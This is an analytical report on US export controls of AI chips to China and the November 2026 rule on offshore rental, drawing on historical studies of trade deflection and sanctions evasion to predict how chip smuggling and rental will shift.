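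The US government approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would have more than ten times the computing power of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

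It is unclear how many of the licensed chips arrived. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). One reason for doubt is that in January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s for a time, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In the same month, however, China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. The Chinese government may have wanted its leading AI companies to have enough chips for urgent work while keeping most of the market for domestic manufacturers.

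Before 19 November 2026, a Chinese developer could therefore get Nvidia's computing power in three ways:

| Way to get it | Best chip | Legal status | Drawbacks for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | H200 | Needs a US licence | Tariff, disclosure of users, pressure from Beijing |
| Offshore rental | Blackwell | Generally lawful | Data has to leave China, and the provider can cut off access |
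| Illicit re-export | Blackwell | Illegal | Higher prices, risk of prosecution |

Direct sales of the H200 mainly compete with smuggled chips of the same class and with rental for jobs that do not need the newest hardware. They also help with work on private data, which cannot go abroad. They do little to reduce demand for Blackwell chips, so a developer training its largest model still has a reason to rent in Malaysia.

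### What happened when rental became harder

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers after the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report that cites four people familiar with the matter. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. Alibaba is turning to its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance to its own designs and the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon. None of them had decided how much to move because they did not know how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

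This is the clearest sign so far that a restriction in third countries has caused supplier diversion. These companies had kept paying for Nvidia's computing power through years of controls on China, even though Huawei's chips were already available. They changed their plans within two weeks of losing easy access to rented computing power. The new spending will not buy equivalent computing power, at least at first. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, TSMC has suspended some orders from Chinese designers, and people in the industry expect slower model development. Chinese cloud companies' total spending on AI is also likely to grow more slowly, so part of the budget may go unspent.

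The response also weakens the argument that offshore rental kept China dependent on American technology at little risk. Rental kept Chinese developers buying from Nvidia, but it also gave them the computing power to build competing models. Closing off rental hurts those developers now and sends their money to Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly those rivals can expand production.

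### How much frontier training happens abroad

No public source shows how much of China's frontier training takes place in other countries. Developers rarely disclose where they train, and a single cluster abroad may handle research, training and customer requests in the same week. The available evidence still supports a rough judgement.

Most of China's computing power is at home, even on a generous assumption about how much Chinese companies use abroad. By Epoch AI's customs count, about 10 per cent of AI compute is in China and 18 per cent is in third countries. If smuggled chips counted in third countries are actually in China, the shares are closer to 15 and 13 per cent. Suppose that Chinese companies use a third of the computing power in third countries, about the same as the share of large Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese owners or customers. Between a fifth and two-fifths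 of their computing power would then be abroad. The true share is probably lower, because Chinese customers are less important in Europe, Japan and the Gulf.

Chinese developers' frontier training probably depends on other countries more than these figures suggest. Developers had reason to do their most demanding training on Blackwell chips rented abroad and to run the finished models on Chinese chips at home. The Financial Times found that pattern in 2025, and a year later Reuters described overseas rental as a "crucial workaround" for training cutting-edge models.

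The first delays after the November rule also suggest that Chinese developers rely on computing power abroad. Z.AI, a Chinese AI start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another start-up, warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its major release cycles from six months to more than a year. If the length of a cycle depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean Moonshot had at least half of its computing power abroad. The share could be higher, because a cycle also includes research, data preparation and testing, which more chips do not always speed up. But a company warning about a new restriction may exaggerate the damage. Z.AI's delay became public within days of the rule, so it may have had other causes too.

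Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that large companies, not just start-ups, depend on foreign data centres. DeepSeek is the main known exception, and it relied on an early stockpile that newer companies do not have. By late 2026, several leading Chinese developers were probably doing a large part of their frontier training in Southeast Asia, and some may have been doing more than half of it there.

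## What past trade preferences and export controls show about evasion

Public evidence on rented and smuggled AI chips is thin, partly because the trade is new. But traders have been getting round unequal rules for decades, and customs offices have recorded their shipments of trousers, yarn and engine parts. Economists have used these records to estimate how much trade changes route after a new rule, how long that takes, and whether production moves too. The last question matters most to host countries, which gain far more from rented chips than from smuggled ones.

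### How rules of origin work

If one member of a free trade area charges outsiders a 5 per cent tariff and its neighbour charges 12 per cent, an outside exporter could avoid the higher tariff by bringing goods in through the first member and trucking them duty-free across the internal border. Rules of origin are meant to prevent this, and modern agreements devote hundreds of pages to them, according to a column on VoxEU.

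There are three common tests:

- Change of tariff class. Customs offices sort goods into a shared catalogue with two-digit chapters, four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings. A product passes if its imported inputs belong to a different chapter or heading from the product itself, which suggests that someone transformed them.
- Value share. A minimum percentage of the product's value has to come from member countries.
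- Specific process. A named step, such as sewing or a chemical reaction, has to take place in a member country.

The rule for men's cotton trousers in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico put into force in 1994, shows how strict these tests can be. *From Final Goods to Inputs* (Conconi, Puccio and colleagues, 2018) explains that trousers made in Mexico had to pass a tariff-class test, which barred the maker from importing inputs from chapter 62 (woven clothing), including half-finished trousers. Inputs under certain headings in other chapters, including those for cotton yarn, also had to come from NAFTA countries, and the trousers had to be cut and sewn in NAFTA territory.

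In 2001, a Mexican producer's trousers did not qualify for duty-free entry because they contained cotton yarn from the Philippines. The producer had to pay a tariff of 9.2 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent in Canada. The amount of yarn made no difference, because the rule for trousers had no alternative test based on value. If the yarn had made up a tenth of the price, the trousers would have qualified under a rule requiring a 60 per cent regional share of value.

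Producers could not easily avoid the rule by importing the material at an earlier stage, because the restricted inputs had strict origin rules of their own. Producers also had to keep records of all their inputs, and false statements could bring criminal penalties.

### What NAFTA's origin rules cost

Producers follow an origin rule only if the preference is worth more than the extra cost of complying. Suppose a pair of trousers sells for $10 and origin status saves 92 cents in US duty. If NAFTA yarn costs 50 cents more per pair than Philippine yarn, the producer buys the NAFTA yarn and gains 42 cents, but the trousers cost 50 cents more to make. If NAFTA yarn costs $1.20 more, the producer buys Philippine yarn and pays the duty. In the first case the rule diverts trade in yarn, although no government has changed the tariff on yarn.

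Conconi and colleagues measured this effect in Mexico. About 90 per cent of NAFTA's origin rules came from an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada, so Mexican companies had little chance to shape them. The researchers coded more than 700,000 links between a final product and an input that its maker could not freely import. They then tested whether inputs with more rules had slower growth in Mexico's imports from countries outside NAFTA, relative to imports from NAFTA partners, between 1991 and 2003.

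On average, NAFTA's rules of origin cut the growth of imports of restricted inputs from non-member countries by about 38 percentage points relative to imports of the same inputs from NAFTA partners. All of this effect came from strict rules on products for which compliance saved a tariff. Rules had no effect on products that were duty-free anyway, or where producers could choose a value test instead. The study measures how much buyers switched suppliers but does not estimate the waste in dollars. It assumes that imports of a given input would otherwise have grown equally fast from both groups of countries.

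Studies of the tariff cuts themselves mostly found less harm. In a 2001 study of the trade agreement between the United States and Canada, Kimberly Clausing compared goods whose tariffs fell by much different amounts. Clausing attributed more than half of the $42 billion rise in US imports from Canada between 1989 and 1994 to the agreement, and found little sign that other countries lost sales.

In a 2007 study, John Romalis compared where the United States and Europe bought their imports. American buyers shifted towards Canada and Mexico for goods on which the tariff preference for those countries had grown, and imports from other countries fell in heavily protected industries. Romalis found more trade diversion than Clausing did, but almost no effect on welfare. Using a 2015 model that Conconi and colleagues discuss, Caliendo and Parro estimated that welfare rose by 1.31 per cent in Mexico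 and 0.08 per cent in the United States, and fell by 0.06 per cent in Canada.

Data centres will probably follow Romalis's pattern of trade diversion with little waste, because their costs differ little between countries in Lokshin's model. A chip preference could therefore move many sites while wasting few resources, and the tests attached to it could do more damage than the relocation.

### Chinese clothes in African factories

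Until the end of 2004, the United States set quotas on imports of Chinese clothing. From 2001, the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) let in clothing from eligible African countries without quotas or duties. The poorer African countries could use fabric from anywhere in the world, as long as they assembled the clothes themselves. South Africa and, for most of the period, Mauritius had to meet rules of origin.

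American imports of African clothing soared, then fell once the quotas on Chinese clothing ended. In *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports*, Rotunno, Vézina and Wang (2013) tested whether some of these imports were Chinese goods shipped through Africa. Using data on narrow categories of clothing from 1996 to 2008, they checked whether China's exports of a product to an African country predicted American imports of the same product from that country.

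They found a link in countries without origin rules, and it was strongest for products in which China had nearly used up its American quota. They found none in South Africa or Mauritius, so it is unlikely that African factories happened to specialise in the same clothes as Chinese ones. Exports to Africa from other large clothing producers, such as India and Turkey, did not predict American imports either.

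Rotunno and colleagues then simulated exports with origin rules and without the quotas. By their back-of-the-envelope calculations, the quotas and the missing origin rules together may account for 64 per cent of Botswana's clothing exports, 45 per cent of Kenya's, 35 per cent of Madagascar's and 23 per cent of Lesotho's. In their manuscript they estimate that direct transhipment made up around half of all clothing exports under AGOA, but in the abstract of the published article they say only that Chinese-owned export platforms explain the boom "in part".

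The African case lies between relabelling and real relocation. Asian companies opened factories, and owned 80 per cent of the 34 garment plants in Kenya's export zone, but local components made up only 3 per cent of the value of Kenyan clothing exports. Rotunno and colleagues think the factories mostly finished clothes that arrived nearly complete, because African countries imported too little Chinese fabric to have sewn everything they sold. But Kenyan plants also bought fabric from Pakistan, Taiwan and Sri Lanka, so they probably did more of the work than the figures for Chinese fabric suggest.

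The European Union also gave trade preferences to African clothing but kept its origin rules, and its imports did not rise sharply. The rules prevented deflection but also kept new factories from opening. The American programme still allows foreign fabric, and *Does AGOA's third country rule damage African textile production?* (African Business, 2026) reports that duty-free access has brought the continent new factories and hundreds of thousands of jobs.

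### Hong Kong's middlemen

Between 1996 and 2001, about 23 per cent of exports from 29 countries to mainland China went through Hong Kong. China charged the same tariff either way, so the detour did not lawfully reduce the duty owed. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei suspected that some Hong Kong middlemen specialised in evading Chinese tariffs. If so, traders should have used the detour more often for goods with higher tariffs.

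Each extra percentage point of tariff raised the share going through Hong Kong by 0.29 points. At the average tariff of about 19 per cent, evasion would therefore account for 19 × 0.29 = 5.5 of the 23 points, or almost a quarter. This is the high end of the results. Comparing each product only with itself over time lowers the estimate to 0.11, so evasion would account for 2.1 points, or less than a tenth. Both estimates leave out goods that smugglers never declared.

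Other explanations for the detour seem weaker. For products whose imports nearly all entered China duty-free under legal exemptions, the tariff had no significant effect on the route. The link between tariffs and the detour also held for simple goods that need no sorting or expert knowledge, where a middleman has less to offer.

This trade did not move any production to Hong Kong. Its middlemen sold access to a market, as the intermediaries in chip smuggling do, and the huge volume of legitimate trade through the same port helped them.

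### Vietnam after the 2018 tariffs

In 2018 and 2019, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Vietnam's exports to the United States then more than doubled, from $49.1 billion in 2018 to $101.9 billion in 2021. *Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026) used records of transactions between companies and found that exposure to the tariffs led firms in Vietnam both to import more from China and to export more to the United States. This pattern could come from relabelled Chinese goods, assembly with Chinese parts, or factories that had moved.

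Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, separated these using nearly all of Vietnam's customs transactions. They counted goods as rerouted if the same narrowly defined product entered a province from China and left it for the United States within one quarter. For each product, the rerouted share of exports is

min(exports to the US, imports from China) / exports to the US

If a province imports $40 million of Chinese chairs in a quarter and exports $100 million of chairs to the United States, the rerouted share is 40 per cent.

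The estimate depends heavily on the size of the area measured. Measured over the whole country, rerouting explains 21.1 per cent of the growth in exports to the United States. But this figure includes cases such as combed wool yarn, which clothing factories in two provinces imported from China while a Swiss-owned mill in a third province exported yarn it had made itself. Measured by province, rerouting explains 8.8 per cent of the growth, or about $4.7 billion. Counting only products that the same company both imports and exports lowers the share to roughly 2 per cent, but this misses goods passed between related companies. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the provincial figure.

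Work done in Vietnam accounts for 39.8 per cent of the growth, more than four times as much as rerouting. Chinese parts and materials account for another 20.4 per cent, and inputs from other countries for 31 per cent. Most of the growth therefore came from real production, although much of it depended on imported parts.

The rerouted share rose gradually, starting three to seven quarters after a tariff announcement. Companies set up after the tariffs accounted for nearly all of the increase, and companies with owners in China or Hong Kong for more than half. The data begin only in January 2018, so the researchers had little pre-tariff data to check these trends against.

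### Goods lost on the way to Central Asia

Sanctions on Russia resemble chip controls more closely than tariffs do, because they ban sales outright. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares monthly exports of sanctioned and other goods from the European Union and the United Kingdom to Russia, its neighbours and the rest of the world. The data run from 2017 to 2023, and the study compares trade before and after March 2022.

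After the sanctions on Russia, exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic grew 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. These countries share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border with few checks. The new supply routes appeared within two to four months.

About half of the extra goods never reached the country on their documents. A truck from Germany to the Kyrgyz Republic normally drives through Russia, and many shipments stayed there. The researchers found this by comparing the exports European countries recorded with the imports the destinations recorded. Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded 89 to 110 per cent of European shipments of one type of vehicle part before 2022, but 30 per cent in 2022.

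Nobody had moved any production. Some of the trade needed a real intermediary in Armenia or Central Asia, but the rest needed only a false destination. The trade was still large, equal to 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic in 2022.

Overall, the extra exports to the three countries replaced less than 10 per cent of the direct sales Russia had lost. But they replaced over half for more than 450 product types, and for portable computers they more than made up the loss. China and Turkey replaced more of the lost sales than evasion did, by selling Russia their own goods. Evasion also raised Russia's costs, because the average price of goods that the three neighbours sold to it rose by about 70 per cent.

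Enforcement had some effect. After the European Union restricted the transit of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) through Russia in February 2023, the shortfall in recorded arrivals shrank for these goods relative to others. The rise in exports was also smaller for products that traders usually pay for with letters of credit (payment guarantees from a bank). Banks have to check their customers and have paid large fines for breaking sanctions.

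Goods also went missing far less often on the way to neighbours outside the customs union, where traders have to record the goods' exit at a border. Recorded arrivals there fell by about 6 per cent relative to European exports, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the three member countries. But these gains may not have lasted. IntelliNews describes a report that shipments of some high-priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025.

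### When a detour does not pay

Despite these cases, most tariff gaps between members of a free trade agreement are not worth exploiting. *Rules of origin and the profitability of trade deflection*, by Felbermayr, Teti and Yalcin, compares the tariffs that members charge outsiders, product by product, and allows for the cost of transport. In 86 per cent of comparisons, sending goods through the member with the lower tariff would lose money, because members usually charge similar tariffs and a detour adds to the cost. If one member charges 5 per cent and another 12, as in the earlier example, a detour that adds 8 per cent to the cost is not worth making. Many origin rules therefore burden honest traders without preventing any detours.

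By the same comparison of tariffs, one-way preferences from rich countries to poor ones should make deflection even less attractive. The African clothing boom seems to contradict this, but American quotas on China drove that boom, and the comparison doesn't include quotas.

| Case | Barrier | Estimated evasion or rerouting | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| African clothing | US quotas on Chinese clothing | 23 to 64% of clothing exports in four countries | Mostly final assembly |
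| Hong Kong | Chinese tariffs of about 19% | 9 to 24% of trade through Hong Kong | Only the route |
| Vietnam | Extra US tariffs averaging 12.5 points | 2 to 21% of growth in exports to the US | Some production, some only the route |
| Russia's neighbours | Bans on exports | Under 10% of lost sales, but over half for 450 products | Only the route |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases by size, but they show that evasion can be large even when the barrier is a tariff, if middlemen already have the contacts and a well-used route.

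The incentive to evade is far stronger for banned chips. Hwang's estimate of what restricted buyers will pay implies a price gap of several hundred per cent, and chips are light for their value. ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia was to pay about $5 million for each 72-chip system. Even if air freight, bribes and false invoices cost a smuggler $250,000 a system, that would be only 5 per cent of the price. Renting chips avoids freight. The finding that most deflection is unprofitable is therefore of little use for predicting evasion of chip controls, but it is a reason to avoid strict tests on trade that nobody would profit from rerouting.

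### CoCom and the neutral countries

The closest precedent for tiered chip access is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies, mostly NATO members and Japan, used it to agree on lists of goods that none of them would freely sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

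Soviet buyers routed goods through neutral countries outside the committee, such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland. In late 1983, Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. A West German dealer had bought it through a company in South Africa, and the shipment then travelled north through Europe. The alleged chip routes through Southeast Asia have the same structure, with a lawful buyer in one country, a forwarder in another and a forbidden customer at the end.

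The United States responded by threatening to delay or refuse licences for neutral countries that let American technology through. In 1985, Congress also added section 5(k) to the Export Administration Act as a reward for cooperation. It allowed a country outside CoCom to get the same licensing treatment as a member if it controlled its own exports about as strictly. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were among the countries that cooperated in this way.

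The AI Diffusion Rule similarly offered to double the quota of governments that gave suitable assurances, but it ended before any government qualified. The Emirati arrangement of 2026 instead favours named companies, which gives customs officers no new powers over other companies. The CoCom approach had an advantage over both because it gave a neutral country a reason to police every exporter on its territory, including those selling machine tools made there.

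It is hard to tell whether the reward or the threat persuaded the neutral countries, since Washington used both at once. There also seems to be no estimate of how much illicit re-export their controls prevented.

CoCom membership did not guarantee good enforcement. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the control units. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the companies described the equipment to their governments as a simpler model.

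An employee of a Japanese trading company that had worked on the deal reported the fraud to CoCom in late 1985. Neither government had discovered it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial, and the affair became public only in 1987. Japan then raised its penalties and hired more licensing staff. In 1988, Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States for three years.

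The military damage from the Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sales remains disputed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines could have made much difference. Norwegian police also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were caught because an insider disclosed the sales, and other companies may have escaped detection because they had no such informant.

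### Five predictions for chips

The precedents differ from AI chips in price, weight and military importance, so these are expectations that later data could contradict.

1. Smuggling routes will move within months, and rental will move more slowly. Goods found new ways into Russia in two to four months, while rerouting through Vietnam took three to seven quarters to build up. If the United States closes one transit country, chip imports in its neighbours should rise within about half a year, and many of the buyers will be new companies. Rental needs buildings and power, so it can move that fast only where data centres already have room.

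2. Illicit re-export will replace a larger share of lost sales for chips than it did for sanctioned goods in general. The average for Russia was under 10 per cent, but portable computers and hundreds of other products did much better. Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute fits that pattern. If inspections account for nearly all the chips in Southeast Asia, this prediction is wrong.

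3. Strict tests with no alternative will drive away lawful business. NAFTA's strict origin rules changed what Mexican companies bought, while rules with a value test as an alternative did not. If cloud companies risk their chip supply whenever a customer has an unclear link to China, they will probably turn away some customers whom the rules allow. An option to prove compliance through an outside audit should reduce that loss, although it would also give evaders something to forge.

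4. Records kept by the host country will do more than promises by the buyer. Sanctioned goods went missing far less often where a border post recorded their exit. Malaysia and its neighbours should therefore see smaller gaps between their trade statistics and China's if they log AI servers on entry and exit and check that the servers are still in place. Some of the traffic will move to countries that do not keep such records, and officials will still miss frauds that only an insider could reveal, as they did in Japan and Norway.

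5. Host countries will lose business when the price gap closes. African clothing exports fell after the American quotas on China ended, because the factories had few other reasons to be there. Southeast Asian data centres face a similar risk, but they should keep more of their business than the clothing factories did, since a building with a grid connection is useful to other tenants and a shortage of power makes it more valuable.

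## The November 2026 rule on remote access, ownership and five transit countries

On 19 November 2026, the United States closed most of the lawful route by which Chinese developers had rented computing power in Southeast Asia. An interim final rule extended licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also introduced licensing for five countries and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect at once because it is interim, but officials are collecting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

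### From owning chips to renting them

The new control builds on the ownership test that took effect on 17 November 2023 for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Most of the companies the test covers are Chinese, but it also covers those from Russia, Iran and the other embargoed countries.

After May 2025, exporters became unsure whether the ownership test still applied, because it shared a paragraph of the regulations with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which the government had promised not to enforce. Their questions prompted the guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the test still applied, because the promise covered only controls based on destination, and only in transactions without a D:5 or Macau company (Crowell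 & Moring, 2026).

The guidance left rental alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the November control a "logical extension" of the ownership test.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that fail the ownership test. This applies wherever the data centre is, including Norway or Japan, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

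Twelve million TPP is a small amount by the standards of AI development. About 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 200 GB300s would reach it. Five of the 72-chip systems that Aolani was buying for ByteDance to use would exceed it, and the cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia was about 108 times the threshold.

The threshold measures the computing power that Chinese customers receive, not the size of the building. Once a site exceeds it, the licence requirement covers every advanced chip bound for that site. Suppose an operator has 10,000 B200s and rents 340 of them to a Chinese company. The operator's supplier needs a licence for the next shipment, even if all the new chips are for a local hospital. If the operator cuts the Chinese customer back to 330 chips, the requirement no longer applies.

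The rule is less clear on how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would add up the computing power of all the customers.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of their networked data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A customer could still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of many unconnected operators. ByteDance would need about 109 such operators to match its planned cluster, and training one model across so many sites would be very slow.

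Serving users is easier to split up because each request needs only a few chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would reverse the pattern of 2025.

### Knowledge, changes of use and the exemption for recommendations

US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. An operator that rents 2,000 B200s to a month-old Singapore company whose engineers all log in from Hangzhou could not rely on a signed promise that the customer has no Chinese parent. The control also covers indirect access, so it applies to a reseller that rents chips and sublets them to a Chinese developer. Data centres, chip factories and exporters have to investigate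 who owns or controls their customers.

Chips that arrived lawfully can need a licence later. US regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. A Malaysian operator that switches a hall of servers from local banks to a Chinese developer therefore makes a transfer, even if no machine moves, and needs a licence if the developer's share exceeds the threshold. This lets officials control rentals without classifying renting itself as an export. Another provision removes the usual allowance for foreign products with only a little US content, according to Morrison Foerster.

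The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or suggest purchases, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would benefit because it could keep a large cluster abroad for ranking videos. But the same chips can train a language model when demand for videos is low, and an operator usually knows little about what its tenants run. The exemption therefore depends on usage records that the tenant largely controls.

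Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do so without one will "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine for an operator that needs them every year, but one that does not plan to expand has less to fear. Chips already on their way on 19 November could still arrive under the old terms for about a month.

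Officials will review rental licences case by case, a more lenient standard than the one for some purchases. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Chinese-owned companies outside China face a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer that wants to use H200s is therefore more likely to get approval by importing them to Beijing or renting them in Johor than by having its subsidiary buy them in Johor.

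### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of illicit re-export there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The four Southeast Asian countries make up most of the region's rental market. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, but TikTok's plans for a large data centre in the state of Ceará may have played a part.

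Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. They must instead file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the 12 million TPP control.

Unlike the Chinese ownership test, which depends on the recipient, this requirement depends on where the chips go. A Malaysian company can therefore still import chips for a site in the Philippines without a licence. Aolani also plans to install some of its next 22,000 chips there.

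The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the five countries to order from foreign factories. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre products unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. Without this change, a Chinese company could have set up a design office in Singapore and ordered AI chips from Taiwan.

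### Three data centres in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to install 10,000 B200s in Johor and rent 4,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of 144 million, 12 times the threshold. The company could instead fill the site with Malaysian tenants, or an American cloud company could build next door.

| Data centre in Johor | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the tenants? |
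|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, Chinese tenant with 4,000 chips | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian operator, local tenants only | Yes | No |
| American cloud company, local customers only | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American cloud company, Chinese tenant with 4,000 chips | No, but monthly reports | Yes |

In the first case, the supplier has to persuade officials that the chips will stay in Malaysia and that the Chinese tenant should have them. If the chips were in place before 19 November, the operator has until 17 February to get a licence for the tenant or reduce the tenant's share to 333 chips.

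The second operator has no Chinese customers but still needs a licence to receive new chips. It can keep using the chips it already has, as long as it does not sell them or change their purpose.

The American company can order the same 10,000 chips and start installing them as soon as they arrive. Its advantage over the second operator comes entirely from its parent's nationality, since the two sites are in the same place and might have the same customers. It loses that advantage only if it takes on a large Chinese tenant.

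### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and the tiers that remain

The November rule deletes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, several of its licence exceptions and its control on model weights. Companies in India or Poland had technically needed a licence for chips and relied on officials not to enforce the requirement. They no longer need one unless they have a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, or rent to such companies above the threshold.

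It is unclear whether the licence requirement for the Emirates still applies. Covington had traced it to the worldwide text that the government has now removed, so it would have lapsed unless officials preserved it in another provision. The table below therefore shows the position under the July rule.

| Buyer or user | Licence for advanced chips? | Condition or starting point for officials |
|---|---|---|
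| Buyers in most countries, such as Germany, Japan, India and Poland | No | No parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Companies on the Emirati approved list | No | Approval of G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 |
| US-owned companies in the five listed countries | No | Monthly reports |
| Other companies in the five listed countries | Yes | Decision on each application |
| Buyers in Saudi Arabia, Central Asia and most other D:1 and D:4 destinations | Yes | Decision on each application |
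| Data centres anywhere that rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Buyers in China and Macau | Yes | Case-by-case review for some chips below 21,000 TPP, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned buyers in other countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |

In early 2026, US licence requirements covered around 40 countries, according to a Bloomberg report that Nenni reposted. The November rule adds five, far fewer than the February 2026 draft, which would have required licences worldwide. But its tiers are more complicated than those of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly assigned tiers by country. Two companies in the same Johor business park can now belong to different tiers, and a company can change tier by selling its shares or signing a new tenant.

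### An ownership test in place of a rule of origin

Like a rule of origin for goods, the ownership test for computing time is meant to prevent trade deflection, but it depends on the customer's ultimate parent instead of where a product was made.

The ownership test is also easier to avoid than most origin rules, because a company can change its legal parent with a few documents, while a factory cannot easily hide that it bought its yarn in the Philippines. Much depends on how the rule defines an ultimate parent. China's GDS owns 25 per cent of DayOne, which would probably not make GDS its ultimate parent, but DayOne's tenant ByteDance clearly fails the test. A Chinese start-up might pass if its founder moved the headquarters to Singapore and sold most of the shares to foreign investors, even if its engineers and models stayed the same.

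The threshold works like the tolerance in an origin rule, which lets a product contain some foreign material and still qualify. A data centre can serve a few Chinese customers without falling under the tenant control, but if it exceeds the threshold by even one chip, the control applies to the whole site. Operators therefore have a reason to turn away small Chinese customers in case they grow, much as Mexican producers avoided foreign inputs under NAFTA. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from the rest.

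AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. That is about five times the cost of the hardware for ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. Much of it is presumably business that officials meant to stop, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once operators have licences. The figure doesn't separate out the customers whom the rule permits, so it doesn't measure the damage to lawful trade.

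### The preference for American cloud companies

The exemption for US-owned companies is a trade preference in Viner's sense, although it applies to sellers of computing time instead of countries. Suppose a Malaysian operator can serve a local bank for 1.00 a year and an American cloud company can do it for 1.04. Before the rule, the bank rents from the Malaysian operator. If the licence adds 0.06, the Malaysian price rises to 1.06 and the bank switches to the American company. This switch is supplier diversion, because serving the bank now takes 0.04 more in resources.

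The exemption changes nothing where the American company was already cheaper, which may well have been true in many cases because large cloud companies buy chips and power in bulk. The preference matters most for local operators that are almost as efficient as the Americans, and for deals where a few months' delay decides the winner.

Officials have a plausible security reason for the preference. They can summon an American company's managers, inspect its records in the United States and fine its parent, but they have much less power over a Malaysian company in Johor. Still, the exemption covers every company with an American parent, whatever its record, while a Malaysian company with ten years of clean audits has to apply. A test based on audits would serve the security aim with less discrimination. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to do this with a certification scheme for operators from any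 country outside the embargoed group.

The preference also gives foreign operators a reason to sell to American owners. A Malaysian operator that sells a majority of its shares to a New York fund might escape the licence requirement without changing its security, equipment or customers. G42, in the Emirates, has the same incentive and faces a deadline. Part of the value of chip access would go to whoever can provide an American parent company.

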